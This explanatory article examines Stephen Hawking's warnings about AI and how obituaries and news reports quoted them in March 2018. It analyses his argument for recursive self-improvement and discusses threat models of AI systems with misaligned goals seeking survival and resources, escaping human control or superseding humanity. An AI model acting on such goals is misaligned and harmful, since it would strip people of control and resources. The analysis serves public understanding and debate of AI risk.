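# Stephen Hawking's AI warnings in the coverage of his death, March 2018

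## Which of Hawking's remarks about AI were quoted when he died?

Stephen Hawking, the British cosmologist, died at home in Cambridge in the early hours of 14 March 2018, aged 76. News organisations around the world covered his death, and many repeated the warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) he had given in his last years. The articles that mentioned AI relied mostly on a handful of sentences from three occasions: a BBC interview in 2014, a speech in Cambridge in 2016, and a speech to a technology conference in Lisbon in 2017.

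AI was never Hawking's field. *Stephen William Hawking*, a memoir by fellow physicists (Carr, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), lists the dangers of intelligent machines among the topics on which he had "no special expertise". He made his name in the 1960s with theorems showing that Einstein's theory of gravity leads, under very general conditions, to singularities, where the theory probably fails. In the 1970s he worked out that black holes have a temperature and so give off what is now called Hawking radiation. He held Cambridge's Lucasian professorship, once Newton's, for thirty years. The public knew him from *A Brief History of Time* (1988), which sold over ten million copies in two decades, and from the computer voice he used after an operation in 1985 took his speech.

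A few terms recur in Hawking's remarks about AI. He used *full artificial intelligence* to mean AI that matches or surpasses humans, unlike the limited systems in use in 2014. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), suggests that it would be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. *Self-improvement* is when an AI redesigns itself, becomes more capable, and so redesigns itself faster. An AI has *aligned goals* if its goals match what people want. *Autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without a human decision each time, and they don't need full artificial intelligence.

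### The BBC interview of 2 December 2014

The best-known remark came from a product launch. Intel had built Hawking a new system for writing and speaking, and the British company SwiftKey had supplied software that learned his habits and suggested the next word. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reported that the system let him write and speak twice as fast. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, interviewed him about the system.

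Accounts of the question Hawking was answering differ slightly. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, it was about his revamped speech system. Cellan-Jones said in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked about AI because machine-learning experts had worked on the upgrade. The AI researcher Mark Bishop, replying to Hawking in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, wrote that the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI. These accounts fit together well enough, since the speech system was the reason for raising AI and Hawking's answer went well beyond it.

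The news site Rappler printed that answer at some length. Hawking said the "primitive forms" of AI already in existence had proved very useful, then warned that full artificial intelligence, once developed, "could spell the end of the human race". He introduced the warning with "But I think", which the BBC's own report left out. The BBC also paraphrased the remark about usefulness and put it further down. Hawking went on to say that AI, once humans had developed it, would "take off on its own" and redesign itself "at an ever increasing ...". He said humans, limited by "slow biological evolution", could not compete and "would be superseded".

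Those few sentences contain an argument, which runs like this when spelled out:

1. Humans build an AI that matches or surpasses them.
2. Designing AI is one of the things humans can do, so this AI can do it too.
3. The AI redesigns itself. The new version is a better designer, and the redesigning speeds up.
4. Human abilities change only as fast as biological evolution allows, which is slowly.
5. The gap widens until humans can't compete.
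6. Machines supersede humans, and that could be the end of the human race.

The rest of Hawking's argument depends on step 2, which he did not state. Chalmers recounts that the statistician I. J. Good had already argued for it in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines, so it can design one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" follows.

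The argument needs several assumptions, one of which is that a machine can match the human mind. Bishop denied this on three grounds: a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them, a computer has no consciousness, and mathematicians have a kind of insight that no algorithm captures. He took the last point from Roger Penrose, with whom Hawking proved the most general of his singularity theorems. Chalmers had already offered a way round such objections. If "intelligence" refers only to what a system does, a machine with no inner life could still be better at design than its makers, and if brains rely on some non-algorithmic physical process, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. That seems right as far as Hawking's argument goes, because a machine could supersede humans without understanding anything.

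Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, raised a different doubt, telling Cellan-Jones that full artificial intelligence was a far distant prospect and that anyone who called it imminent should be taken with "a big pinch of salt". But Hawking's remarks to the BBC didn't say when it would arrive, so Medlock's doubt doesn't affect Hawking's argument.

Step 3 carries more weight. Why should each redesign make the next one faster? Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common way of modelling the loop:

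dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly current capability contributes to further progress. With r = 1, capability grows exponentially. With r above 1, it approaches infinity at a finite date (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since something would stop it first). With r between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Hawking's "ever increasing rate", read literally, is true for any r above zero, including r = ½, where capability grows only as the square of time. The runaway growth that most readers will have pictured therefore needs a stronger assumption than the one he stated.

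Self-improvement also has practical limits. Ord says a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the time each round of improvement takes can shrink no further. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that self-improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to hold it back, because new ideas have to be tested in compute-heavy experiments.

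Researchers still disagree about where this loop would lead, though few now treat it as science fiction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees accepted that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about timing, and those in universities were more doubtful of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In August 2026, Ord wrote that AI companies increasingly talked of having an AI do a growing share of the work of building its successor.

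Hawking defended step 4 with numbers at the same launch. He told the Financial Times that genetic engineering might improve the human race, but that people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would double their speed and memory twelve times, a factor of about 4,000, before the first improved humans grew up. This comparison doesn't quite support step 3. Human engineers, not computers redesigning themselves, produced the doubling he cited, known as Moore's law, and Chalmers treats a gain in speed and a gain in intelligence as logically independent.

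The argument is weakest between steps 5 and 6. An AI could leave humans far behind and then help them, or take no notice of them. To get from "can't compete" to "the end of the human race", Hawking needed a premise about what the AI would want, and his BBC remarks don't include one. They also assume that nobody stops the process. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise of his own version, meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected a good outcome, but he said in the same BBC report that people cannot know whether a machine cleverer than them would leave them "infinitely helped", or "ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed by it". Hawking used the same phrase in a speech three years later.

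### The Cambridge speech of 19 October 2016

Hawking supplied the missing premise about goals in a short, friendly speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, to people about to start work on the problem. The £10 million research centre joined Cambridge with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. He opened by joking that we spend a great deal of time on history, "which, let's face it, is mostly the history of stupidity", so a centre for the future of intelligence made a welcome change.

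In the transcript, which the centre published as *LCFI Launch* (Hawking 2016), Hawking then turns to the assumption that Bishop had attacked. He believed there was "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and said it followed that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence, "and exceed it". The claim about emulation does follow, but the claim about exceeding human intelligence also requires that human brains are not already near the limit of what is possible. Hawking left out this premise, which Chalmers, for one, considers very likely.

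Hawking next described the state of the field, citing self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go as signs of things to come. He then discussed the benefits of AI before mentioning any danger. He said AI might help undo some of the harm that industrialisation had done to nature, and that people would surely aim to end disease and poverty. Success in creating AI, he said, "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation".

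Hawking then warned, "But it could also be the last", unless people learned to avoid the risks. He named four dangers: powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy, and, in the future, an AI with "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. The last supplies the premise missing from his 2014 BBC argument, an AI whose goals are not aligned with people's. The other three don't depend on machines overtaking humans. Bishop, who rejected the 2014 argument, feared autonomous weapons because existing AI falls so far short of human intelligence. Hawking did not mention self-improvement in the speech, though his BBC argument depended on it.

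Hawking summed this up in the sentence that newspapers kept, saying that the rise of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to ...". He continued, "We do not yet know which." That was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and he was glad "that someone was listening to me". He ended by calling the centre's work crucial to the future of civilisation and of the species, and wishing it luck. In the speech, then, the line is a reason for funding research. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* took its headline from that line, and in March 2018 the Jersey Evening Post quoted the speech at length, next to a line from an interview Hawking had given to the magazine *Wired*.

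### The Lisbon speech of 6 November 2017

A year later Hawking spoke by video link at the opening night of Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Feedzai, a company that uses AI to prevent fraud, had invited him. The Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) put the arena audience at 15,000.

In Lisbon, Hawking reused much of the Cambridge text with small changes, sometimes word for word, including the passages on brains and computers, on industrialisation, and on disease and poverty. In Cambridge he had said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation and could also be "the last". In Lisbon he said it could be the biggest event "or the worst. We just don't know." David Meyer's *What the Late Stephen Hawking, Who Studied the Universe's Past, Said About* (2018), published in *Fortune* on the day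 Hawking died, quoted the Lisbon version.

The two speeches are easy to mix up because Hawking repeated the Cambridge summing-up in Lisbon. Lucy Ingham's *Stephen Hawking* gives long extracts from the Lisbon speech, in which the "best or the worst thing" sentence closes the list of dangers, and Evolving Science reported it in the same place. The Irish Times used the sentence for the headline of its Lisbon report, *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity*. So "best or worst thing" on its own could come from either speech, but "biggest event … or the worst" points to Lisbon and "could also be the last" to Cambridge.

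Right after saying "We just don't know", Hawking said that we cannot know whether AI will help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or "conceivably" destroy us. Carpenter had listed the same options in the BBC's 2014 report, in the same order and nearly the same words. Hawking's line about clever machines that would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" also closely matches a sentence by the reporter in that report. The two matches suggest that whoever drafted the speech had the report to hand, though Hawking may have remembered it. The BBC had quoted Carpenter as the less gloomy voice, but his phrase became a Hawking warning, and Andrew London used it in the headline *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*.

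In his harshest sentence of the evening, Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to prepare for, and avoid, the potential risks". Much of the rest of his talk was about that preparation. He asked the audience to think about making AI beneficial to society as well as more capable, and recommended research across disciplines, from law and economics to computer security. He also described a draft report by members of the European Parliament that proposed rules for robots and a European agency to advise on them. Near the end he said "I am an optimist", and that he believed AI could work in harmony with people.

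| Date | Occasion | Exact phrase | Sentence next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2014 | BBC interview with Rory Cellan-Jones, at the launch of the new speech system | "could spell the end of the human race" | Just before: the primitive forms of AI already in use "have proved very useful" |
| 19 October 2016 | Opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity" | Just after: "We do not yet know which." |
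| 6 November 2017 | Web Summit, Lisbon, by video link | "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, or the worst" | Just after: "We just don't know." |

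## Which obituaries and news reports gave his AI warnings prominence?

Few of these remarks appeared in the formal obituaries, which recount and assess a person's whole life and which a specialist has usually prepared in advance. Of eleven from March 2018, ten contain nothing about AI. The warnings got far more space in companion articles, which outlets publish alongside an obituary (a list of the person's predictions, for example), and in some news agency stories, which many outlets reprint.

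### The formal obituaries

Dennis Overbye's obituary in The New York Times, *Stephen Hawking Dies at 76; His Mind Roamed the Cosmos*, doesn't mention AI, although it covers Hawking's opinions outside physics. Overbye wrote that the news media reported Hawking's views on everything from national health care to aliens "as if he were a rolling Delphic Oracle", and judged that nothing caused as much furor as his remarks about religion. He also quoted Hawking's warning, which the obituary dates to a 2007 talk in Hong Kong, that nuclear war, "a genetically engineered virus" or some danger nobody had thought of yet could wipe out life on Earth.

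Roger Penrose wrote The Guardian's obituary, *Mind over matter*, and spent most of it on the physics he and Hawking had shared. He didn't mention AI, which is more surprising than Overbye's omission because Bishop had used Penrose's argument about mathematical insight against Hawking in 2014. Penrose was also willing to disagree with Hawking in the obituary, and called his change of mind about whether black holes destroy information unfortunate, "in my own opinion". But outside physics he wrote about Hawking's character, his finances and how daunting it was to be his student.

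Some obituaries raised the possibility of disaster on Earth without mentioning AI. The Associated Press (AP) obituary, Robert Barr's *Stephen Hawking, best-known physicist of his time, has died* (2018), reports Hawking's 2008 warning against keeping all of humanity's eggs "in one basket, or on one planet". The Washington Post's obituary exists in two versions with nearly the same text. The longer is Joel Achenbach's *He saw a universe without limits*. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reprinted the other, crediting Boyce Rensberger. Both mention Hawking's call to colonise other worlds but not AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Stephen Hawking, who redefined the view of the universe for scientists and public alike* contains no warnings about the future.

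Two technology sites also reprinted obituaries that didn't mention AI. The Australian site of the magazine CIO ran a short one from Reuters, Stephen Addison's *Physicist Stephen Hawking, who conquered the stars, dies at 76* (2018). TechCentral, a South African site, ran one from Bloomberg by David Henry, who came closer to the subject than most. He wrote that by 2017 Hawking was spending more time thinking about humanity's future and had concluded that people should leave Earth.

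*Professor Stephen Hawking 1942–2018*, from his own university, Cambridge, also leaves out AI. It doesn't mention the 2016 speech, which the university had publicised, or the research centre he opened. Andrea Stone's *Stephen Hawking, Famed Physicist, Dies at 76* (2018), for National Geographic, and the obituary in Physics World don't mention AI either. The Physics World obituary does include his advertisements for an optician, his withdrawal from a conference in Jerusalem, and his fear that a disaster on Earth could wipe out the human race.

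Many obituaries dwelt instead on his illness. In USA Today, Alia Dastagir reported that disability advocates and social media users objected to phrases such as "overcame his disability", and cited the first sentences of the Washington Post and CNN obituaries as examples.

The BBC's main news report, *Stephen Hawking: Visionary physicist dies aged 76*, includes a summary of Hawking's life and discoveries but isn't a formal obituary. The BBC changed it 16 times, according to News Sniffer, a site that records edits to news articles. The eighth and ninth versions don't mention AI, and neither does the text now on the BBC's site.

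### Two AFP stories on the same day

The only formal obituary of the eleven that discusses AI came from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). In *Stephen Hawking: a brief history of genius* (2018), under the subheading "Life on Earth at risk", AFP quoted much the same list of disasters as Overbye, then turned to what Hawking had said "more recently". It began with the benefits, saying that AI could help to end disease and poverty, and then quoted two parts of the 2016 Cambridge speech: the "biggest event" line and the warning about autonomous weapons and oppression by the few.

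AFP dropped the "could also be the last" sentence that came between those two parts. The passage is therefore milder than the speech.

AFP's report on the tributes, *World mourns British scientist and cultural icon Hawking* (2018), includes only one of his AI warnings, the 2014 "end of the human race" one. AFP gave no date or occasion for it and didn't mention any benefits of AI. The warning comes near the end, after Hawking's views on Donald Trump and Brexit and just before his meetings with four popes.

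AI takes up 77 of about 860 words (9%) in AFP's obituary and 24 of about 820 (3%) in its report on tributes. Neither story gives the subject prominence, though the shorter passage has the harsher message. Phys.org, a science news site, carried both AFP stories and Barr's AP obituary on 14 March, so what its readers learned about Hawking and AI depended on which of the three they opened. Newsweek Pakistan's *Renowned scientist Stephen Hawking dies, aged 76* reprinted the AFP obituary and kept the line about disease and poverty.

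### The articles that featured AI

The Press Trust of India (PTI), another news agency, mentioned AI in the first sentence of its story. Business Standard published the story as *Stephen Hawking warned Artificial Intelligence could replace human race* at 2 p.m. Indian time on 14 March (8:30 a.m. in Britain). About 180 of its roughly 580 words concern AI, a far larger share than in either AFP story. Most of the rest covers his other warnings, about climate change, overpopulation, war and aliens.

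PTI combined pieces of Hawking's 2014 BBC answer with a remark to *Wired* in 2017, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether". Business Standard's headline seems to merge the two, taking "replace" from *Wired* and "human race" from the BBC. The only mention of AI's benefits is half a sentence on how useful its primitive forms had proved.

PTI also separated Hawking's statement that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded" from the rest of his BBC answer. It put the statement several paragraphs further down, straight after a passage on climate change, population and the misuse of technology, where a reader could not tell that he meant competing with AI.

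The next day the Indian news site Rediff published *AI debate* (2018), with the *Wired* remark under the headline. Its opening is so close to PTI's that Rediff probably worked from the agency's text, in which case the two articles count as one source.

The BBC took more care in its companion article, *Stephen Hawking's warnings*, which covers leaving Earth, AI, climate change and contact with aliens. The AI section, headed "Rise of the machines?", starts with the "great opportunities" that Hawking saw in AI, then quotes the 2014 sentence and his remark that existing AI had already proved very useful. It also includes replies from academics, some of whom thought he was drawing on outdated science fiction. Bradley Love of University College London agreed that there were risks, above all to jobs, but thought climate change and weapons of mass destruction were more worth worrying about than "fanciful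 killer AI robots". The sections on leaving Earth and aliens also give a sceptic's view or a second opinion, and a closing section on "controversial headlines" reports the astronomer Martin Rees's doubts about the attention Hawking received.

In *Fortune*, Meyer also put AI second, between a section on doomsday and one on where humans might go instead. After a sentence on self-improving AI, he wrote that Hawking's views "weren't entirely gloomy" and listed less disease, less poverty and a reversal of climate damage as possible gains. Meyer was unusual in quoting the 2017 Lisbon speech.

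Several smaller or more specialised outlets featured AI too:

- The Jersey Evening Post devoted a whole article to it. Its extract from the 2016 speech leaves out disease and poverty, so the benefits appear only as a general possibility.
- International Business Times opened a list of five famous predictions with AI. It used the 2016 speech, under a heading that AI would "transform or destroy" society.
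- PortSwigger, a web security company with its own news site, gave AI a separate heading and used the 2014 BBC interview. It wrote that Hawking had claimed robots could "soon" be capable of wiping out humanity, although his BBC remarks set no date.
- The CEO Magazine chose his remarks on work. Hawking expected AI to destroy middle-class jobs as automation had destroyed factory jobs, and thought everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if people shared the wealth that machines produced.
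- The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that he had spent his last months warning about AI, alien invasions, overpopulation and global warming.

Outlets usually chose the 2014 sentence, which appeared in AFP's report on tributes and in BBC, PTI and Rediff coverage. The "best, or the worst thing" line from 2016 is much harder to find. The Jersey Evening Post printed it, but it is missing from the BBC, PTI and *Fortune* articles and from both AFP stories, although the AFP obituary quotes the same speech. The *Wired* remark appeared in more places, even though it came from an interview rather than a major speech.

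| Outlet | Author | Type of article | AI? | Remark quoted | Benefits of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Dennis Overbye | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| The Guardian | Roger Penrose | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| AP | Barr | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| Los Angeles Times | Not named | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| Washington Post | Achenbach; Boyce Rensberger in the Press Herald | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
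| Reuters | Addison | Formal obituary, short version | No | – | – |
| Bloomberg, in TechCentral | David Henry | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| University of Cambridge | Not named | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| National Geographic | Stone | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| Physics World | Not named | Formal obituary | No | – | – |
| AFP, obituary | Not named | Formal obituary | Yes | 2016 Cambridge speech | Yes, first |
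| BBC, main report | Not named | News report | No | – | – |
| AFP, tributes | Not named | Agency story | Yes | 2014 BBC interview | No |
| PTI, in Business Standard | Not named | Agency story | Yes, in the headline | 2014 BBC interview; *Wired*, 2017 | Half a sentence |
| BBC, warnings | Not named | Companion article | Yes, second of four subjects | 2014 BBC interview | Yes, first |
| *Fortune* | Meyer | Companion article | Yes, own section | 2017 Lisbon speech | Yes |
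| Jersey Evening Post | Not named | Companion article | Yes, whole article | 2016 Cambridge speech; *Wired*, 2017 | In passing |

These are all surviving web copies, and several are reprints. Editors often shorten agency stories, so a line missing from a reprint may have been in the original. They include no printed pages or radio or television coverage. Searching for Hawking and AI favours articles that mention AI, which makes them look more common than they were. Other outlets, including CNN and *Nature*, also published obituaries, so ten out of eleven is not a rate for the press as a whole.

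### Why the coverage split

None of these writers explained why they included or omitted AI, so the reasons have to be inferred. One is probably that some drafts were old. The Los Angeles Times published its long obituary at 9:45 p.m. local time, 4:45 a.m. in Cambridge on the night Hawking died, so most of it must have been written beforehand. The Press Herald credits Rensberger as a former Washington Post writer, which also suggests an old draft.

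The most recent dated remark by Hawking in the Los Angeles Times obituary is from 1989. In Barr's it is from 2008, in Overbye's from 2011, and in the Washington Post and Reuters obituaries from his 2013 memoir. All of these predate his BBC interview of December 2014. AFP's obituary, the only one of the six that mentions AI, includes his 2016 comments on Trump and Brexit.

Old drafts can't be the whole explanation, though. Overbye, Barr and the Los Angeles Times all mention the 2014 film about Hawking's life, so someone had updated those obituaries without adding AI. The University of Cambridge and Henry quoted remarks he made as late as 2017 but also left AI out. More likely, these writers focused on what they considered central to his life: black holes, a bestselling book and decades of survival with a fatal disease. AI was a late interest outside his field.

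The 2014 sentence suited articles that compiled his predictions a few hours after his death, because it was short, alarming and easy to understand without any physics. An outlet that published both a main report and a list of predictions could also divide the material between them, as the BBC may have done when it left AI out of its main report.

Whether an article mentioned AI seems to have depended more on its subject than on its author's profession, and AI tended to come up when the subject was Hawking's view of the future. Penrose, a physicist, left AI out, but so did Barr, a news agency reporter. In Powell's *Stephen Hawking departs, leaves a big black hole*, Peter Tuthill, a physicist at the University of Sydney, named AI first among the debates to which Hawking had contributed. Three companion articles in USA Today covered what Hawking taught us about the universe, five facts about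 him and his "memorable musings", and the copies that a mailing list reposted do not mention AI.

Even then, the AI warning competed for attention with an older one, that people should settle other planets. Hawking had been saying this for decades, according to the BBC's companion article, whereas his BBC interview about AI was little more than three years old when he died. Overbye, Barr, Henry and the Washington Post all chose space over AI when they wrote about humanity's future.

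## What did the short quotations leave out?

The sentence outlets quoted most in March 2018, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", doesn't explain why or when machines would harm anyone. Hawking had addressed both questions in October 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. According to the archived session, *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs 2023), users began sending questions on 27 July, Hawking chose those he felt able to answer, and the forum's moderators posted his answers in October, so he had time to think about his replies. Rediff printed two of the answers when he died, but most of the coverage left them out.

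### Competence, not malice

A teacher of AI told Hawking that students arrived believing in "evil AI", partly because of how the media presented him. The teacher thought the real danger was code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. In his reply, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, Hawking agreed that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said" and added, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared humanity to ants in a valley where someone is building a hydroelectric dam. The builder has nothing against ants but floods their anthill anyway.

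Hawking's anthill analogy explains why capable machines would harm people, which his BBC argument did not. The ants die because the builder is good at building dams and their survival isn't part of the plan. This doesn't require the builder to hate the ants or to be conscious. The analogy also implies that the danger grows with ability, since a feeble AI with the wrong goals can't do much damage.

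A biologist questioned why an AI would want anything that people have, arguing that animals compete for resources because evolution selected them for reproducing, and that an AI has no such history. Hawking agreed, and said that a designed AI could in principle have any goal. He then borrowed an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AI is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it survives and has more resources. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably come to seek both, and people might lose the resources it took. This conclusion is only probable, because Omohundro's argument shows that resources are useful for almost any goal, not that every AI would take them from people. An AI with a small, finite task might gain too little from doing so.

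Hawking didn't stick to this explanation, and some of his remarks gave some support to journalists who pictured hostile machines. In Cambridge and Lisbon he talked about an AI with "a will of its own", which is closer to the film villain the teacher was complaining about. In the *Wired* interview, as Rediff quoted it, he reasoned that if people design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that improves and replicates itself. In that scenario, the danger starts with a person who builds such an AI on purpose. (Rediff also ran a sentence from the 2014 BBC interview into the *Wired* quotation.)

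### A hundred years

A recent graduate in AI asked Hawking on Reddit whether his warnings were about current developments or about preparing early for something in the distant future. Hawking replied, "The latter." He said AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or wouldn't, arrive in their lifetimes.

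Readers of Silicon UK, a technology news site, got a very different impression in March 2018. Its tribute said that Hawking had predicted in 2015 that humanity "has just 100 years left before the machines take over". He had made the original remark earlier that year at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London, and it got worse with retelling:

- Tech Monitor, which quoted the talk at length, has him saying that computers "are likely to overtake humans with intelligence within the next 100 years".
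- In CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015), computers "will overtake humans with AI at some within the next 100 years". A word has dropped out after "some", and "likely" has gone too.
- Silicon UK took the same wording from the news site Techworld for *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015), and added the line about humanity having 100 years left.
- Its 2018 tribute kept that line and dropped the quotation.

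Tech Monitor's version is probably the most accurate, because nearly the same words, including "likely", appear in Hawking's last book. Computers could also overtake people in intelligence without seizing control. In both versions, Hawking says in the next sentence that people must make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours, which suggests he did not think a takeover was certain.

Hawking's figure of a hundred years was loose. He based it on Moore's law, and at Zeitgeist he said that computers double their speed and memory every two years, which makes 50 doublings in a century, a factor of about 10¹⁵. In the book he put the doubling time at eighteen months, which makes about 67 doublings and a factor of about 10²⁰. The second factor is 100,000 times larger, yet he arrived at the same hundred years, so he can't have calculated it from the rate of growth.

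"Likely" within a century is compatible with his advice on Reddit, since he never claimed to know for sure. He was inconsistent, though, about how close the danger was. In June 2014 he told the comedian John Oliver that AI could be a real danger "in the not too distant future", a remark Brown quotes in *Stephen Hawking's Warning on Robot Automation is More Relevant than Ever*. He used almost the same phrase to the Financial Times that December. Ten months later he told the graduate he was thinking of the distant future. A century may not seem long to a cosmologist, but most newspaper readers would hear two different levels of urgency.

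### Who would own the machines

In his last answer on Reddit, Hawking addressed a user's question about automation and unemployment, rather than machines outwitting people. He wrote that once machines can make all that people need, "the outcome will depend on how things are distributed". Everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

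He returned to the subject in a Guardian column in December 2016, where he expected only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles" to survive. The World Economic Forum published a summary of the column, in which Hawking connects widening inequality with the votes for Trump and Brexit. This danger doesn't require superintelligence, and governments could address it with taxes and benefits.

Reddit users shared this answer again when Hawking died. Peters (2018), in *Here's What Stephen Hawking Said About The Future Of Humanity*, found it back on the site's front page, and Brown reported that a post of it on a socialist forum had received nearly 7,000 upvotes. So one of Hawking's most widely shared remarks about AI that week was about how wealth is distributed.

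Boing Boing's *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018) summed up his last Reddit comment as "robots aren't the problem, capitalism is". Hawking had written about owners lobbying against redistribution but hadn't mentioned capitalism, and in the same session he had explained at some length how machines could be a problem. The word "final" was also misleading, both there and in Price's headline, *Stephen Hawking's final Reddit post was an ominous warning about the future*. The comment was the last from his account, but it was almost two and a half years old, and he had gone on talking about AI until late 2017.

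The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, disputed the answer in *Stephen Hawking's Final Warning* (2018). It called his worries unwarranted, arguing that technological innovation improves everyone's lives by replacing old industries with new ones. That is true of much of economic history, but it doesn't fully answer Hawking. He was asking what happens if machines produce *everything*, in which case displaced workers have no new industry to move to.

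### The people who signed with him

Hawking made several of his main statements about AI jointly, and AI researchers were among the co-signers. The short quotations left this out, so a reader could easily think he was alone in giving these warnings.

In May 2014, seven months before the BBC interview, Hawking published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four began with a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine and argued that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

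The article goes into more detail than the BBC interview. It starts with the possible benefits of AI, including an end to war, disease and poverty. It then turns to the dangers, which are autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and eventually machines that improve their own design until people can't control them. The four wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was researching the problem. They compared this to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and merely promising to leave the lights on.

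The Independent named only Hawking in its headline. Later that year, Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* credited the article to him alone and called him a Nobel winner. Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, though his co-author Wilczek did.

Two open letters followed in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology, drafted the January letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It is a mild document in which the signatories recommended research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, across fields from economics and law to computer security, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* pointed out that they weren't calling for a ban on AI research.

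*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and all three founders of DeepMind. Hawking repeated parts of the letter almost word for word in Lisbon in 2017, including the line about AI systems doing what we want, so some of what sounded like his personal appeal was text that thousands of people had already signed.

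The July letter was about autonomous weapons, and it was much more urgent. In the copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), the signatories expected such weapons "within years, not decades". They argued that if one major power developed them, others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, they would become cheap, armies would mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them on the black market. The signatories admitted that replacing soldiers with machines might reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but thought this would also make it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover remotely piloted drones, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents. The low cost they feared would also make a ban hard to enforce.

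Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter at its launch, including 14 current and past presidents of organisations in the field. The letter later reached 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Silicon UK mentioned the letter in its tribute, and Rediff quoted from it.

### Did Hawking moderate his view?

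Silicon UK ended its account by saying that, after the warnings of 2014 and 2015, Hawking "later moderated his position" and said that AI could turn out very well or very badly for humanity. The line it quoted comes from the 2016 Cambridge speech.

Hawking expressed the supposedly moderate view before the alarming one, and he went on expressing both. In May 2014, he and three co-authors wrote that people were facing "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history", and he said much the same on Reddit in 2015.

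| Date | Occasion | Benefit he named | Danger he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Independent article | An end to war, disease and poverty | AI could be the last event in human history |
| December 2014 | BBC interview | Existing AI already very useful | The end of the human race |
| 2015 | Zeitgeist conference | "Huge" potential benefits | Computers likely to overtake humans |
| October 2015 | Reddit answers | Leisure for all, if people share the wealth | Goals not aligned with ours; mass poverty |
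| October 2016 | Cambridge speech | An end to disease and poverty | An AI with a will of its own |
| November 2017 | Lisbon speech | Repair of damage to nature | The worst event in the history of civilisation |

The *Wired* remark also suggests that Hawking had not softened his view. A year after the Cambridge speech, he said that AI might replace humans altogether, and Fortune (2017) noted at the time that he had made the claim before.

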